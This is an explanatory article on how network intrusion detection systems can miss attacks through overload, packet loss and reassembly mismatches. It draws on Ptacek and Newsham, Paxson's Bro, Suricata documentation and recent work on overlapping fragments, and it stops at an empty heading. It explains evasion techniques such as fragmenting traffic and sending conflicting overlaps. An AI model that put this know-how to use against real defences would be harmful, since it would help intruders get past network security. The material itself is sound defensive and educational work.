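# Overloading network intrusion detection systems: how attacks get past unexamined, and how to design and test against it

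## What a network intrusion detection system does and how it can miss an attack

A network intrusion detection system (IDS) is a computer that reads the traffic between other computers and raises an alert when it finds an attack. Organisations usually place one where their network meets the internet, or at the border between two internal networks. Host-based intrusion detection systems instead run on the protected machines and work from the operating system's logs. They have better information about what happened on their own machine, but someone has to install one on each. A network IDS needs no change to the machines it watches. Paxson considered this an immense advantage in *Bro*, his paper on the monitor (now called Zeek) that he built at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in the 1990s. He had to cover several thousand machines run by many different people.

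An IDS that receives more traffic than it can process leaves some of it unexamined, and an attack in that traffic raises no alert. Paxson pointed out that an attacker can cause a traffic spike deliberately instead of waiting for one, and he designed his monitor on the assumption that someone eventually would.

### From the wire to an alert

In the 1990s, attackers tried to gain access to web servers by requesting a small Unix program called phf. Ptacek and Newsham (1998) used this attack as the running example in *Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service* because every IDS they tried could recognise it.

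The request starts as a line of text. The sending machine hands it to TCP, the protocol that delivers most internet data reliably and in order. TCP gives each piece of the text a sequence number, and the next layer down adds the addresses of the sender and receiver. The machine then sends the text as one or more packets, each with a header that contains these addresses and a payload that holds some or all of the text. A short request fits in one packet, but TCP lets the sender split it at any point.

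While packets travel to the web server, the IDS captures a copy of them. A network card normally ignores packets addressed to other machines, so the card in an IDS runs in "promiscuous mode", which makes it accept every packet that reaches it. The operating system puts the copies into a buffer, a limited stretch of memory, and the IDS program reads them from there. If packets arrive faster than the program reads them, the buffer fills up and the operating system discards new copies before the program reads them, which is called a packet drop. The web server still receives the original packets.

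Next, the IDS works out which TCP connection the packet belongs to. It identifies the connection by the address and port number at each end (a port number marks a service or program on a machine). For every connection it watches, the IDS stores the sequence numbers in use and any data it has not finished processing.

The IDS then reassembles the stream, which means putting the pieces of a connection back in order so that it can read the whole message. If it is looking for "phf", and one packet ends in "ph" and the next begins with "f", scanning each packet separately will miss the match. Paxson notes that such a split can happen by accident as easily as by design. Remembering the end of the previous packet helps only if no packet goes missing or arrives late. The IDS therefore has to sort the pieces by sequence number and, where there is a gap, hold everything that comes after it, because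 the text it is looking for may run across the gap. Paxson's monitor releases the memory once the receiving machine has acknowledged the data, since that machine will not accept a different version afterwards. Suricata, an open-source inspection program, also waits for the acknowledgement before inspecting TCP data in passive mode, according to the *IPS Concept* page of its current documentation.

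Once the text is in order, the IDS compares it with signatures, which are stored patterns of known attacks. In the simplest case, it searches for a string, such as "phf" in a web request. If it finds a match, it logs the time, the addresses and the request, and notifies someone.

None of this works on text that the IDS cannot read. Scarfone and Mell (2007), of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in their *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)*, advise organisations to put the sensor where something else has already decrypted the traffic, or to run host-based software on the machines at either end. Most web traffic is now encrypted, so an IDS in the wrong place can miss the phf request without being short of anything. (The guide is old, but in a note of July 2022 NIST had nothing newer to offer: it had retired a draft revision from 2012.)

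### Passive and inline inspectors

The IDS in this example is passive, meaning that it reads a copy of the traffic. The copy comes from a network tap, a device attached to the cable, or from a switch's "spanning port", to which the switch copies the traffic passing through it. Spanning ports are cheap and convenient, but a busy switch may not copy every packet, so the IDS can miss packets it had the capacity to process.

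An inline inspector sits in the path of the traffic and forwards each packet itself, so it can also block packets. Blocking separates prevention from detection, and an inline system that does it is an intrusion prevention system (IPS). The word "inspector" covers both inline and passive systems. Passive inspectors are more common, according to InformIT's *Introduction to Network-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*, a textbook excerpt.

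A passive IDS can also try to stop attacks, but with less success. It can send both ends of a connection a forged message to close it, but the message often arrives after the attack has succeeded. It can also instruct a firewall or router to block the attacker's address. Ptacek and Newsham warned that an attacker can exploit this by forging the sender's address, which anyone can do on many kinds of packet, to make the IDS block addresses the organisation needs, such as those of its name servers. Scarfone and Mell recommend placing the system inline if you want it to block attacks and keeping it passive if you don't.

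### Failing open and failing closed

Ptacek and Newsham describe what happens to a network when its intrusion detection system stops working with two terms taken from firewalls, the devices that control which connections may enter a network. A system is *fail-open* if its protection ends when an attack disables it, and *fail-closed* if the network stays protected. When a fail-open firewall crashes, traffic passes uninspected, so anyone who can crash the firewall can get past it. Good firewalls fail closed. When one crashes, no traffic gets through, which keeps the attacker out but also cuts off the organisation's connection.

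A passive IDS reads a copy of the traffic, so packets don't wait for it. When it crashes or falls behind, packets still reach their destinations, leaving the network available but unprotected. This is called failing open, and operators cannot configure a passive IDS to fail any other way. Ptacek and Newsham concluded that a passive network IDS is "inherently fail-open". An attacker therefore aims to disable the IDS while keeping access to the machines behind it.

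A passive IDS can fail open even if its software has no bugs, and better software only makes the failure rarer. The failure can also be partial, since an IDS that reads nine packets in ten has failed open for the tenth. An operator could add a device that cuts the link whenever the IDS dies, but part of the system would then control the traffic, so the system would no longer be passive. The device would also let anyone who can crash the IDS take down the whole network.

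An inline inspector carries the traffic, so if its program stops and nothing else forwards the packets, they stop too. Overload (work arriving faster than the inspector can finish it) can make a passive sensor drop packets and miss an incident, but an inline sensor that drops packets interrupts someone's connection, and even one that drops none may delay traffic unacceptably. Scarfone and Mell recommend inline sensors that can recognise high load and then either let certain kinds of traffic through without full analysis, which is failing open for that traffic, or discard low-priority traffic, which is failing closed. A passive monitor always fails open, whereas an inline one can be set to do either. Suricata, for example, blocks by default when it runs inline and hits an internal limit.

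Passive Suricata can wait for the receiver to acknowledge data before inspecting it, but inline Suricata has to inspect new data immediately, together with the data just before it. It therefore scans many bytes more than once, which reduces performance, according to its documentation. Running inline also gives Suricata some control over what the protected machine receives. If two packets carry different versions of the same stretch of data, Suricata accepts the version that arrived first and rewrites the other to match.

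### Misreading the traffic and not examining it

That last feature addresses a different problem from overload. A detection system can miss an attack because it misclassifies traffic it examines or because it never examines the traffic.

An IDS can misread traffic because it has to predict what another machine will do with each packet, while sitting elsewhere on the network and usually running different software. Ptacek and Newsham named two forms of misreading. In *insertion*, the IDS accepts data that the protected host rejects, so harmless padding can break up the pattern the IDS is searching for. In *evasion*, the IDS rejects data that the host accepts, so it misses part of the attack. All four commercial products they tested had both kinds of fault.

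Their third category, denial of service, mostly concerns traffic that goes unexamined. An attacker finds an operation that uses processor time, memory, disk space or capture capacity on the IDS, and makes the IDS perform it until the resource runs out. When processor time runs out, the capture buffer overflows as described above. An IDS that runs out of memory may quit.

The causes are separate, but one can lead to the other. When a packet is lost between two ordinary machines, the sender detects the loss and sends the packet again. A passive IDS has no practical way to request another copy, and it cannot easily tell a lost packet from a late one. If it misses enough packets, it can lose track of the sequence numbers. It may then be unable to make sense of the connection even after the overload has passed and every new packet is arriving, so a few seconds of overload can leave far more than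 a few seconds of traffic unexamined.

Paxson (1997), in *Attacks on the monitor*, part of a conference paper that came out in the same month as Ptacek and Newsham's, drew the lines differently:

- **Overload.** The attacker first gives the monitor more than it can keep up with, then attempts the intrusion, which the monitor would ordinarily have caught.
- **Crash.** The attacker first puts the monitor out of action, either with input that triggers a programming fault or by exhausting its memory or disk, and then proceeds.
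- **Subterfuge.** The attacker misleads the monitor about what the traffic means.

Subterfuge corresponds to insertion and evasion. Overload and crash both fall under what Ptacek and Newsham call denial of service, but they list exhausted memory alongside exhausted processor time, while Paxson treats running out of memory as a kind of crash. Their denial of service also includes abusing an IDS's countermeasures to disrupt legitimate traffic, which has no counterpart among Paxson's three classes. The journal version of Paxson's paper describes their denial of service only as this abuse, although they discuss resource exhaustion first and at much greater length.

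In Paxson's scheme, a successful subterfuge attack leaves no trace, but overload and crash attacks can leave one if the designer has arranged for it. Bro periodically reports how many packets it received, how many the packet filter dropped because the buffer was full, and how many the network interface dropped. A watchdog timer also checks whether Bro is still stuck on the same packet as at the last check. If so, the watchdog logs this and kills the program, and the script that runs Bro starts a plain traffic recorder in its place. An intrusion after a crash will raise no alert, but the operator can find it later in the recorded traffic, unless it happened in the short gap before the recorder started.

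A drop count gives the number of packets that went unread but not their contents, and it is useless if no one looks at it. An operator can still watch for overload as it happens, but the only real option against misreading is to test beforehand.

Paxson assumed that an attacker has the monitor's full source code but controls only one end of any connection and cannot see the site's policy script, the file that tells Bro what to do about the events it detects. He also suggested keeping attackers unsure how powerful the monitor is and how busy it usually gets, because an attacker who cannot tell whether the overload has worked risks being detected. This is sensible, but it seems a weak defence for a site whose monitor is a well-known product with a published speed rating.

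### Why the inspector runs short before the machines it protects

A network intrusion detection system reads the traffic of every machine it watches, while a web server handles only its own. To interpret each packet, it must follow each conversation as the receiving machine would. According to Ptacek and Newsham, this means simulating the operation of all the machines it watches, so it uses more resources to handle network traffic than any other system on the network. For example, packets sent to an address where no machine exists take up some bandwidth, but only the intrusion detection system has to process them.

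The inspector's memory is also limited. A TCP connection can stay open indefinitely without carrying any data, so the inspector eventually has to discard its records of some silent connections. If it waits too long, a flood of meaningless connections will fill its memory. But discarding records too soon means losing track of connections that are still open, which an attacker can exploit by waiting long enough between packets.

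Ptacek and Newsham thought that monitors kept up only because networks rarely run at full capacity. In his journal paper, Paxson reported that his site made about 1.2 million connections on a typical day and transferred 40 gigabytes, over a link that could carry 100 megabits per second. That is an average of roughly 3.7 megabits per second, under 4% of the link's capacity. A monitor that easily handled the average load would have faced about 27 times as much traffic if someone had filled the link.

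Bro kept up with traffic partly by not examining all of it. The packet filter in Paxson's paper captured the full contents of only six services, including file transfer and remote login. Web connections made up 75 to 80% of the total, but the filter generally captured only the packets that open and close them. Bro would therefore not have read the phf request, even if the attacker had done nothing to evade it.

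Many organisations handle heavy traffic by buying more sensors and dividing the traffic among them, but Scarfone and Mell warn that this can reduce accuracy. If two steps of an attack go to different sensors, and each step looks harmless on its own, neither sensor may recognise the attack.

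## Checking that the inspector and the protected host read the same traffic

An IDS that receives every packet and has processor time to spare can still miss an attack if the protected host reassembles them into a different message. Fixing this requires the IDS, or a device in front of it, to store more data or do more work, which brings the system closer to overload.

### Insertion and evasion, letter by letter

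Ptacek and Newsham use the word ATTACK to explain both faults. An attacker sends the word to a host one letter per packet, and the IDS raises an alert if it finds the word in the stream.

In an insertion, the attacker adds a packet containing the letter X that the host will reject, for example because its checksum is wrong. A checksum is a number calculated from a packet's contents that lets the receiver detect damage. The host discards the X and reads ATTACK, but an IDS that doesn't verify checksums keeps the X and reads ATXTACK, which matches no signature.

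In an evasion, the attacker sends part of the attack in a packet that the host accepts but the IDS rejects. If that packet carries the second A, the host reads ATTACK and the IDS reads ATTCK. For instance, TCP allows data in the first packet of a connection, and an IDS that starts reading only once the connection is open will miss it. Ptacek and Newsham found more insertion vulnerabilities in the products they tested, but they considered evasion easier to exploit and more damaging, because an attacker can carry on an entire session in packets that the IDS rejects.

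An IDS has to accept and reject the same packets as the host they are addressed to. If it is less strict than the host, an attacker can insert packets that only the IDS accepts. Making the IDS stricter prevents some insertions, but if any protected host is more lenient than the new rule, an attacker can evade the IDS with packets that only that host accepts. For example, most operating systems of the time rejected UDP packets with bad checksums, but some older ones might accept them. An IDS that discards these packets misses any that the older machines accept, while an IDS that keeps them can be misled by packets that the newer machines reject.

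### What a packet does not reveal

Many mismatches are bugs in the IDS. For example, an IDS that ignores the IP header checksum accepts packets that nearly every host would discard, and its developer can fix this by adding the check. Ptacek and Newsham call a case *ambiguous* when the IDS cannot reach an important conclusion about a packet without a second source of information. They list nine such cases but don't claim the list is complete. Two depend on the network's layout, one on the host's configuration, and six on the host's operating system.

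The hop count is one of the two that depend on the network's layout. Every IP packet carries a number that each router lowers by one, and a router discards the packet when the number reaches zero. If several routers sit between the IDS and the host, a packet can have enough hops left to pass the IDS but too few to reach the host. The IDS can read the number, but it needs to know how many routers remain on the path to determine whether the number is high enough.

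A host's configuration can determine whether it accepts a packet that uses source routing, which lets the sender specify a packet's route. Administrators can set many operating systems to refuse such packets. Two otherwise identical machines may therefore treat the same packet differently, and the inspector cannot tell from the packet which setting the destination has.

Overlapping fragments are the best-known case that depends on the operating system. When a packet is too large for a link, IP can break it into fragments. Each fragment carries an offset, which gives its place in the original packet, and the receiving machine uses the offsets to reassemble the packet. A sender can set the offsets so that two fragments overlap but contain different data where they do.

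Suppose a host has received A, T, T, A and K, with a gap where the C belongs. A fragment containing CH then arrives. The C fills the gap, but the H overlaps the K. In Ptacek and Newsham's comparison, 4.4BSD, Linux, HP-UX 9.01 and Irix 5.3 used the new data and reassembled ATTACH, while Windows NT 4.0 and Solaris 2.6 kept the old data and reassembled ATTACK. An IDS that applies one fixed rule to all these systems will reassemble the data incorrectly for some of them.

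The result also depends on where the overlap falls. If the new fragment contains IC, with the I landing on the second A, the systems that preferred new data in the previous case should keep the old data, producing ATTACK rather than ATTICK. So "prefers new data" doesn't fully describe how even a single operating system handles overlaps.

Knowing a host's operating system isn't always enough to predict which packets it will accept. A host that has run out of memory discards packets it would normally accept, and the IDS can't easily detect this.

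### The 1998 experiment

Ptacek and Newsham tested how commercial products handled these problems. They put three machines on a small network with no other traffic: the IDS, a target host running FreeBSD 2.2, and a machine that sent packets from scripts. Each script sent a variation of the phf request to the target, where a program printed whatever text the operating system passed to it.

The target acted as a control. If the program printed the request, the attack had arrived intact and the IDS should have reported it. If the host had rejected the packets, the IDS should have reported nothing. The experimenters didn't need to see inside the products, because the presence or absence of an alert showed how the IDS had interpreted the packets.

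Two of the 27 tests were baselines that sent the request without any tricks, to confirm that the IDS was working. The other 25 varied things such as the fragments, the order of the TCP data, how the connection opened or closed, and the validity of the packets. When a product missed an attack, Ptacek and Newsham restarted the product, repeated the test several times, and ran a baseline again before recording a miss.

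The four products were RealSecure, NetRanger, SessionWall-3 and NFR. NFR was a programmable monitoring engine from which a customer could build an IDS, and the version tested was a beta. NetRanger was sold only with its own hardware, which the pair could not afford, so they tested another organisation's copy over the internet and could not run seven of the tests on it.

All four products passed both baselines, but none detected the attack in any fragmentation test it was given. NetRanger was given six of these tests and the others seven. The failures included the simplest case, in which all the fragments arrived once and in the right order. An attacker could get past any of these products just by fragmenting every packet. A separate check with a UDP packet confirmed that NFR's code for reassembling fragments worked, but NFR still failed to find patterns in a TCP stream that arrived in fragments.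 A buyer would not have discovered this failure by asking whether NFR reassembled fragments.

The number of correct results in four groups of tests was as follows:

| What the tests varied | RealSecure | NetRanger | SessionWall-3 | NFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack split into IP fragments | 0 of 7 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 7 | 0 of 7 |
| Attack in packets the host rejects | 0 of 3 | 1 of 2 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
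| Attack in the first packet of a connection | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| Unusual openings and closings of connections | 1 of 5 | 1 of 2 | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

The second and third rows show the cost of strictness. SessionWall-3, which Ptacek and Newsham judged the strictest of the four, correctly ignored every packet that the host would reject, but it also ignored an attack that the host accepted. RealSecure and NFR did the opposite. (Ptacek and Newsham warn against using the number of failures to rank the products, since one bug can fail a whole group of tests.)

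One of the remaining nine tests checked whether the IDS waits for the host to acknowledge data before acting on it. Only RealSecure and SessionWall-3 took this test, and neither waited. The other eight involved TCP data that arrived out of order, twice, overlapping or with odd sequence numbers. Their published results are unreliable because the results table and the accompanying text contradict each other. The table shows all four products detecting the attack in tcp-3 to tcp-5, which the paper defines as the duplicate and overlap tests. According to the text, however, RealSecure missed every attack that involved duplicates, and SessionWall-3 and NFR mishandled overlaps. The PDF and web versions of Ptacek and Newsham have the same product results, so comparing them doesn't resolve the contradiction. Their tables differ only in the expected results for tcp-2 and tcp-6, which are opposite in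 the two versions, and the web version's values fit the test definitions.

A change of numbering would explain both problems. If rows tcp-2 to tcp-5 contain the results of the tests defined as tcp-6 to tcp-9, and vice versa, then the PDF's expected results are all correct and the table agrees with the text about all four products. The swap would also explain why the text calls tcp-8 the test with conflicting duplicates, when the definitions number that test tcp-4. If this is right, all four products handled out-of-order TCP data, and each failed at least one test of duplicates or overlaps. This is only a guess, but anyone who cites the paper on TCP overlaps should rely on the text rather than those rows.

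The experiment did not test denial of service. The abstract describes every product as vulnerable to "each of our attacks", and denial of service is one of the three classes in the paper's title, but none of the 27 tests was designed to exhaust an IDS's resources. Ptacek and Newsham argued that such attacks were possible based on how an IDS uses processor time, memory and bandwidth. Their argument may well be sound, but the experiment did not measure how much traffic any product could handle. It showed that four products from the 1990s misread variations of one attack, and three of those products were tested on an idle network with a single type of target.

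### Rewriting the traffic before anyone reads it

One remedy is to remove the ambiguity from the traffic. *Network Intrusion Detection* (Handley, Paxson and Kreibich, 2001) proposed a traffic normaliser, which sits in the path of traffic entering a site and repairs packets as they pass. It can hold fragments until the last one arrives, join them, and send on a single whole packet. If two fragments conflict, the normaliser picks one version and sends it to both the host and the IDS, so there is no need to know which version the host would have accepted. Inline Suricata does something similar when it rewrites conflicting data to match the version that arrived first.

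A normaliser has to do this for all traffic, harmless or not, and it has to keep up. Handley and colleagues wrote a working version, *norm*, that processed 100,000 TCP packets per second in a test that copied them from one part of memory to another. The test left out the work of receiving packets from a network card and sending them out again. From this rate, they extrapolated that a version in the operating system's kernel, on ordinary PC hardware, could handle a 100-megabit link in both directions and withstand a flood of small packets.

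According to *Network Intrusion Detection*, the more protection a normaliser gives, the more information it must hold about connections, the more it slows itself and those connections, and the more it interferes with what the two ends are trying to do. For example, a normaliser can raise every low hop count so that any packet the IDS reads will also reach the host, but this breaks traceroute, a diagnostic program that maps a route by sending packets with deliberately low counts. Handley and colleagues preferred a design that each site could adjust, instead of looking for one best compromise.

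Some repairs create traffic. In one that Paxson (2001) describes, when a packet that resets a connection is leaving the site, the normaliser forwards it and sends an extra acknowledgement after it. The acknowledgement does no harm, since the receiver will reject or ignore it, but the normaliser has to send one for every reset, and the receiver sometimes answers with another packet.

A normaliser sits inline, even when the IDS it protects from misreading traffic is passive. Anyone who overloads the normaliser delays or stops everyone's packets.

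### Telling the inspector how each host reassembles

Another remedy, active mapping, dates from 2003 and leaves the traffic unchanged. Software surveys the site in advance and builds a profile of each host that records where it sits on the network and how its TCP and IP code resolves ambiguous cases. The IDS looks up the profile of each packet's destination and interprets the packet as that host would. A lookup takes much less computation than rewriting every packet, but the IDS still has to reassemble all the traffic, and someone has to keep the profiles accurate.

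Snort and Suricata, two of the most widely used open-source inspectors, now work on this principle. *Overlapping data in network protocols* (Aubard, Mazel and colleagues, 2025) describes how the operator can assign a reassembly policy to each protected host by its IP address. A policy is a set of rules for which data to keep when two pieces overlap. Zeek, formerly Bro, uses one policy for all hosts and lets the operator switch on alerts for overlaps.

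Ptacek and Newsham also recommended such alerts, and thought that a connection made up entirely of overlapping pieces was almost certainly an attack. But the alert only shows that something is wrong, not what it is. An overlap by itself is also weak evidence, because the most common kind is an ordinary retransmission, in which a sender repeats the same data. To tell a harmless repeat from a conflicting one, the IDS has to keep the earlier copy and compare the two.

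The policies in Snort and Suricata come from tests that Novak and Sturges published in 2005 and 2007. Operating systems have changed since then, so Aubard and colleagues tested them again. Two pieces of data can be arranged in 13 ways, depending on where each starts and ends and which arrives first, and they overlap in nine of these. The team sent all nine overlapping arrangements to systems including Windows 11, Debian 12, FreeBSD 14.1 and OpenBSD 7.6. They used a service that returns whatever it receives, so the reply showed which data the host had kept. For Snort, Suricata and Zeek, they wrote a signature for each possible result and checked which alerts appeared.

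Windows and Linux had changed the way they reassemble IPv4 fragments, while TCP policies had hardly changed. All three inspectors could still be made to read something different from the host, even though the team assumed that the operator had given every host the closest available policy. For Debian 12, that was the general Linux policy, and the newest Linux version that Novak and Sturges had tested was 2.4. An operator who follows the manual exactly can therefore still have an inspector that reassembles traffic the way hosts did twenty years ago.

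To exploit this gap, an attacker has to know or guess how both the host and the inspector reassemble traffic. Guessing isn't hard, according to Aubard and colleagues, because common tools can identify a host's operating system from its packets, and a correctly configured inspector will have the matching policy. The attack also has to travel unencrypted, which rules out much of today's traffic. An attacker might still interfere with how the inspector reads the start of an encrypted connection, where certificates are exchanged. The experiments establish that the gap exists, and several recent vulnerabilities of this general kind in intrusion detection systems have been rated high or critical in severity, but none of this evidence measures how often attackers exploit the gap.

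(Anyone who goes on to read this work should know that Aubard and colleagues define the two terms by their target. In their usage, an insertion delivers malicious data that only the inspector reads, perhaps to exploit a bug in it or to waste its analysts' time with false alarms. In the 1998 sense, an insertion can hide an attack on the host, as the X did.)

### When more than two pieces overlap

Snort and Suricata apply rules for pairs of overlapping pieces even when three or more overlap. A follow-up paper, *Overlapping IPv4, IPv6, and TCP data* (Aubard, Mazel and colleagues, 2025), checks whether this works.

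Three pieces form three pairs, and each pair can stand in any of the 13 relations, which gives 13 × 13 × 13 = 2,197 combinations. Most are impossible. For example, if the first piece ends before the second begins, and the second ends before the third begins, the first cannot overlap the third. That leaves 409 combinations. The team's tool generates all of them, along with the 13 arrangements of two pieces. It sends each in several contexts, for example with an extra piece of data in front of the overlap, sent first or last, because earlier tests had shown that surrounding data can change the result of the same overlap. For TCP there were 11 contexts, so the tool ran 11 × (409 + 13) = 4,642 tests.

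Almost every network stack (the networking code in an operating system or device) had its own policy. Aubard and colleagues then wrote programs to predict how each stack would handle three pieces from how it had handled two. The predictions worked for only 25 of 61 stacks. For the rest, an inspector with perfect rules for pairs would still get some triples wrong, so they conclude that inspectors should stop applying pair rules to triples. They don't offer a replacement that works for every host. A replacement would presumably need far more rules for each operating system, and someone would have to repeat the tests whenever the networking code changed.

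The tests also found eight errors across OpenBSD, Suricata, Snort and two smaller stacks. In each case, the code reassembled overlapping data incorrectly, rather than just following a different policy. Such errors can let an attack evade pattern matching or cause a denial of service. The Suricata error listed in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities now has a patch, and OpenBSD has fixed its two errors.

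An inspector can't rely on hosts to follow the IPv6 standard, which has banned overlapping fragments since 2017. Di Paolo and colleagues, whose work Aubard and colleagues review, found that none of the Linux, Windows and BSD-based systems they tested complied with it. If all hosts handled overlaps the same way, the inspector would not have to guess how each one reads them.

### What accurate reading costs

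An IDS could in principle follow every interpretation instead of choosing one, but each ambiguity with two outcomes doubles the number of streams it has to track, so ten in one connection would produce 1,024. Creating ambiguities takes an attacker far less work than following them takes the IDS. Software on the protected host could also report what the host received, so the IDS wouldn't have to guess, but someone would have to install it on every machine.

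Watching for the host's response takes fewer resources, but it still uses memory. Many hosts send an error message when they reject a packet with a malformed option, and an IDS could wait for that message before deciding how to interpret the packet. Ptacek and Newsham point out that the IDS would then have to remember every such packet while it waited, which gives an attacker another way to use up its memory. The lack of an error message also doesn't prove that the host accepted the packet, since some systems limit how many error messages they send.

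An operator who tunes the inspector for speed to offset some of this overhead should run the reassembly tests again afterwards. Oprea, in another study that Aubard and colleagues review, set up Suricata according to a guide to "Extreme Performance Tuning" and found that attackers could exploit differences in IPv6 reassembly when it was protecting Windows 10, OpenBSD 7.4 or FreeBSD 14.0. Their summary doesn't compare this setup with Suricata's ordinary settings, so the tuning may not have caused the problem.

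Even fragments that don't overlap can make an IDS less accurate when it runs short of memory. The IDS has to store each fragment until the rest of the packet arrives, and an attacker can send large numbers of fragments from packets that will never be complete, so the IDS eventually has to delete old ones. Hosts also delete old fragments, after a delay that depends on the operating system. If the IDS waits longer than the host, it may build a packet from fragments that the host has already deleted, which is an insertion. If it deletes them sooner, the host may complete a packet whose earlier fragments the IDS no longer has, which is an evasion. An IDS that normally waits exactly as long as the host will therefore start to misread traffic if a memory shortage forces it to delete fragments early.

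## Finding where packets are lost and what the loss does to detection

A passive IDS inspects copies of packets, and these copies can be lost at four points between the cable and the signature match. Losses at each point are counted in a different place, so an operator who checks only one count may see no loss while the IDS is missing attacks.

| Where copies go missing | Cause | Where to find the count |
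|---|---|---|
| The switch's copy port | The switch has more to copy than the port can carry | The switch's port statistics |
| The network card | The operating system collects packets from the card too slowly | The card's statistics, such as `rx_missed_errors` |
| The kernel's capture buffer | The inspection program reads packets too slowly | The kernel's drop count, which the IDS can read and log |
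| The inspection program | The program reaches a limit on its memory | The program's own statistics |

### From the switch to the inspection program

Most network links carry traffic in both directions at once, so a 1-gigabit link can carry up to 2 gigabits per second in total. A copy port sends all of this to the IDS in one direction. If the total exceeds 1 gigabit per second, a switch with a 1-gigabit copy port discards the excess copies. A network tap with a single output port can have the same problem, according to Active Countermeasures' *Packet Loss, or "Why Is My Sniffer Dropping Packets?"*. More expensive taps commonly have a separate output for each direction.

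The network card stores packets briefly until the kernel, the core of the operating system, collects them. If the kernel is too slow, the card runs out of room and drops packets. On Linux, the command `ethtool -S` lists the card's counters, which may have been running for much longer than the IDS. In the sample output on Suricata's *Statistics* page, the card had received 35.4 billion packets, while Suricata had processed only 452 million. An operator should therefore take two readings and subtract the first from the second.

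The kernel then copies each packet into a buffer for the inspection program. On BSD systems, the Berkeley Packet Filter (BPF) does this. When a packet arrives, the card's driver passes it to BPF, which runs a filter supplied by the inspection program to decide whether to keep the packet and how many of its bytes. BPF copies those bytes into the buffer, but discards the packet if the program has not read earlier ones fast enough to leave room. According to the BSD manual at man.bsd.lv, the counter `bs_drop` records these discards. It does not include packets that the filter rejected, so Bro could have reported no drops while its filter left out the contents of most web connections.

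Suricata logs the kernel's figures as `capture.kernel_packets` and `capture.kernel_drops`, but their meaning depends on the capture method. With AF_PACKET, which is built into Linux, `kernel_packets` counts only the packets that reached Suricata. With PF_RING, it also counts dropped packets. If six million packets arrive and the kernel drops one million, `kernel_packets` is five million with AF_PACKET and six million with PF_RING. Dividing drops by packets therefore gives 20% with AF_PACKET and the true loss rate, 16.7%, with PF_RING.

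Suricata can also reach its memory limit for TCP after it has read a packet. It then stops tracking some connections or storing some data, and counts these cases in `tcp.ssn_memcap_drop` and `tcp.segment_memcap_drop`. By default, it writes all its statistics to a log every eight seconds.

Bro periodically reports dropped packets through an event called `net_stats_update`, which Paxson describes in *Overload attacks* (1997). A site's policy script can respond to this event like any other, for example by warning the operator. The report covers drops at the network card and in the kernel buffer, but not at the switch.

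### Losses before the inspector

In 2018, Greg Grasmehr, a security analyst at the California Institute of Technology, tried to find out why Suricata seemed to miss alerts on a 10-gigabit link. The network staff told him everything was fine on their side, and he spent "countless hours" testing configurations and rule sets. The cause was a saturated copy port on an upstream switch. Once someone fixed it, Suricata handled the traffic easily with more than 57,000 rules switched on. A faster machine for Suricata would not have helped, because the missing packets never reached it.

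Grasmehr's account appears in the email thread *Missing Alerts?* (2019), in which Michał Purzyński suggests how to recognise this fault. The direct way is to monitor the switch's drop counts, which most switches make available to a monitoring system. The IDS can also provide indirect evidence, because if a receiver acknowledges TCP data that the IDS never received, the IDS's copy must have been lost. Zeek uses such gaps to estimate loss in `capture_loss.log` and records known drops in `stats.log`. If `capture_loss.log` shows losses and `stats.log` shows none, Purzyński advises checking upstream.

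His rule for Suricata is similar. The problem is upstream if `tcp.reassembly_gap`, the count of missing stretches in TCP streams, is above zero while kernel drops and memory-limit drops are both zero. He offered this tentatively and invited Suricata's developers to correct him. The rule needs two more checks, because the network card may have dropped packets that don't appear in the kernel's count, and Suricata lists bad checksums as another cause of gaps.

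None of this works for UDP, the simpler protocol that carries most domain name lookups. UDP packets have no sequence numbers, so if a switch fails to copy a packet, the IDS has no gap to count.

A packet loss rate that looks negligible can still affect many connections. In the documentation's example, Suricata reported at shutdown that it had dropped 78,093 of 451,674,222 packets, and it printed the rate as 0.0% when the exact figure was 0.017%. Statistics that appear to come from the same run list 789 gaps and 41,184 TCP sessions. If every gap was in a different session, 1.9% of the sessions had a gap, about 110 times the packet loss rate. The true share could be lower, since one session can have several gaps. Suricata had not reached its memory limits, but it had received 8,358 packets with invalid checksums, which may account for some or all of the gaps.

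### How a buffer fills

Suppose 1.2 million packets arrive every second, the IDS inspects 1.0 million, and the kernel's buffer holds 2 million. (At 910 bytes per packet, the average in Suricata's example, this is 8.7 gigabits of traffic per second and 1.8 gigabytes of buffer.) The backlog grows by 200,000 packets per second, so the buffer fills in 10 seconds. After that, the kernel discards 200,000 packets per second, or one in six.

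The drop counter stays at zero for those first 10 seconds, even though the IDS is already overloaded. To get a warning before the losses start, an operator has to watch how full the buffer is. A full buffer also delays alerts by two seconds, the time the IDS takes to inspect the 2 million packets ahead of each new one.

Doubling the buffer to 4 million packets delays the first loss to 20 seconds, after which the kernel again discards one packet in six. Leblond, the Suricata developer in charge of packet capture, calls a larger buffer a workaround that uses memory and fails when the excess traffic lasts longer than a burst (*Suricata and XDP, Performance with a S like Security*, 2018). A buffer does help with short bursts. If the overload in the example lasts eight seconds, the backlog reaches 1.6 million packets, and the IDS eventually inspects them all. But if traffic then falls only to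 800,000 packets per second, the IDS needs another eight seconds to clear the backlog, and a second burst during that time has less buffer space.

Long-term averages hide this kind of loss. Suppose the overload lasts one minute, and 500,000 packets arrive per second for the rest of the hour. The kernel discards 200,000 packets per second for 50 seconds, or 10 million of the hour's total of about 1.84 billion. The hourly loss rate is 0.54%, but an attack during those 50 seconds arrives while the IDS is losing 16.7% of packets.

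The example also treats the IDS as a single queue, while Suricata divides the work among several threads, each of which can run on its own processor core. *Suricata and XDP* (Leblond, 2019) points out that one thread has to receive all of a connection's packets to reconstruct it. Suppose each of ten threads can inspect 100,000 packets per second. A single large backup that sends 150,000 packets per second will overload its thread, which will miss at least a third of what it should inspect, even if the other nine are almost idle. Any other connection assigned to that thread will lose packets too. A tunnel, which wraps many connections inside one, can also overload a thread, because all its traffic may go to the same one.

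According to Active Countermeasures, common causes of spikes in packet loss include large backups, other scheduled transfers, floods aimed at a server, and badly configured network scanners. Inspection can also slow down while traffic stays the same. Each extra rule takes computing time, and Snort's default rule sets have most rules switched off because the full set could make Snort drop packets, according to *The use of Flow Features in Lossy Network Traffic Compression* (Smith and Hammell, 2019). Some inputs also take far longer to inspect than others, as the next section explains.

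### Why detection falls faster than the packet count

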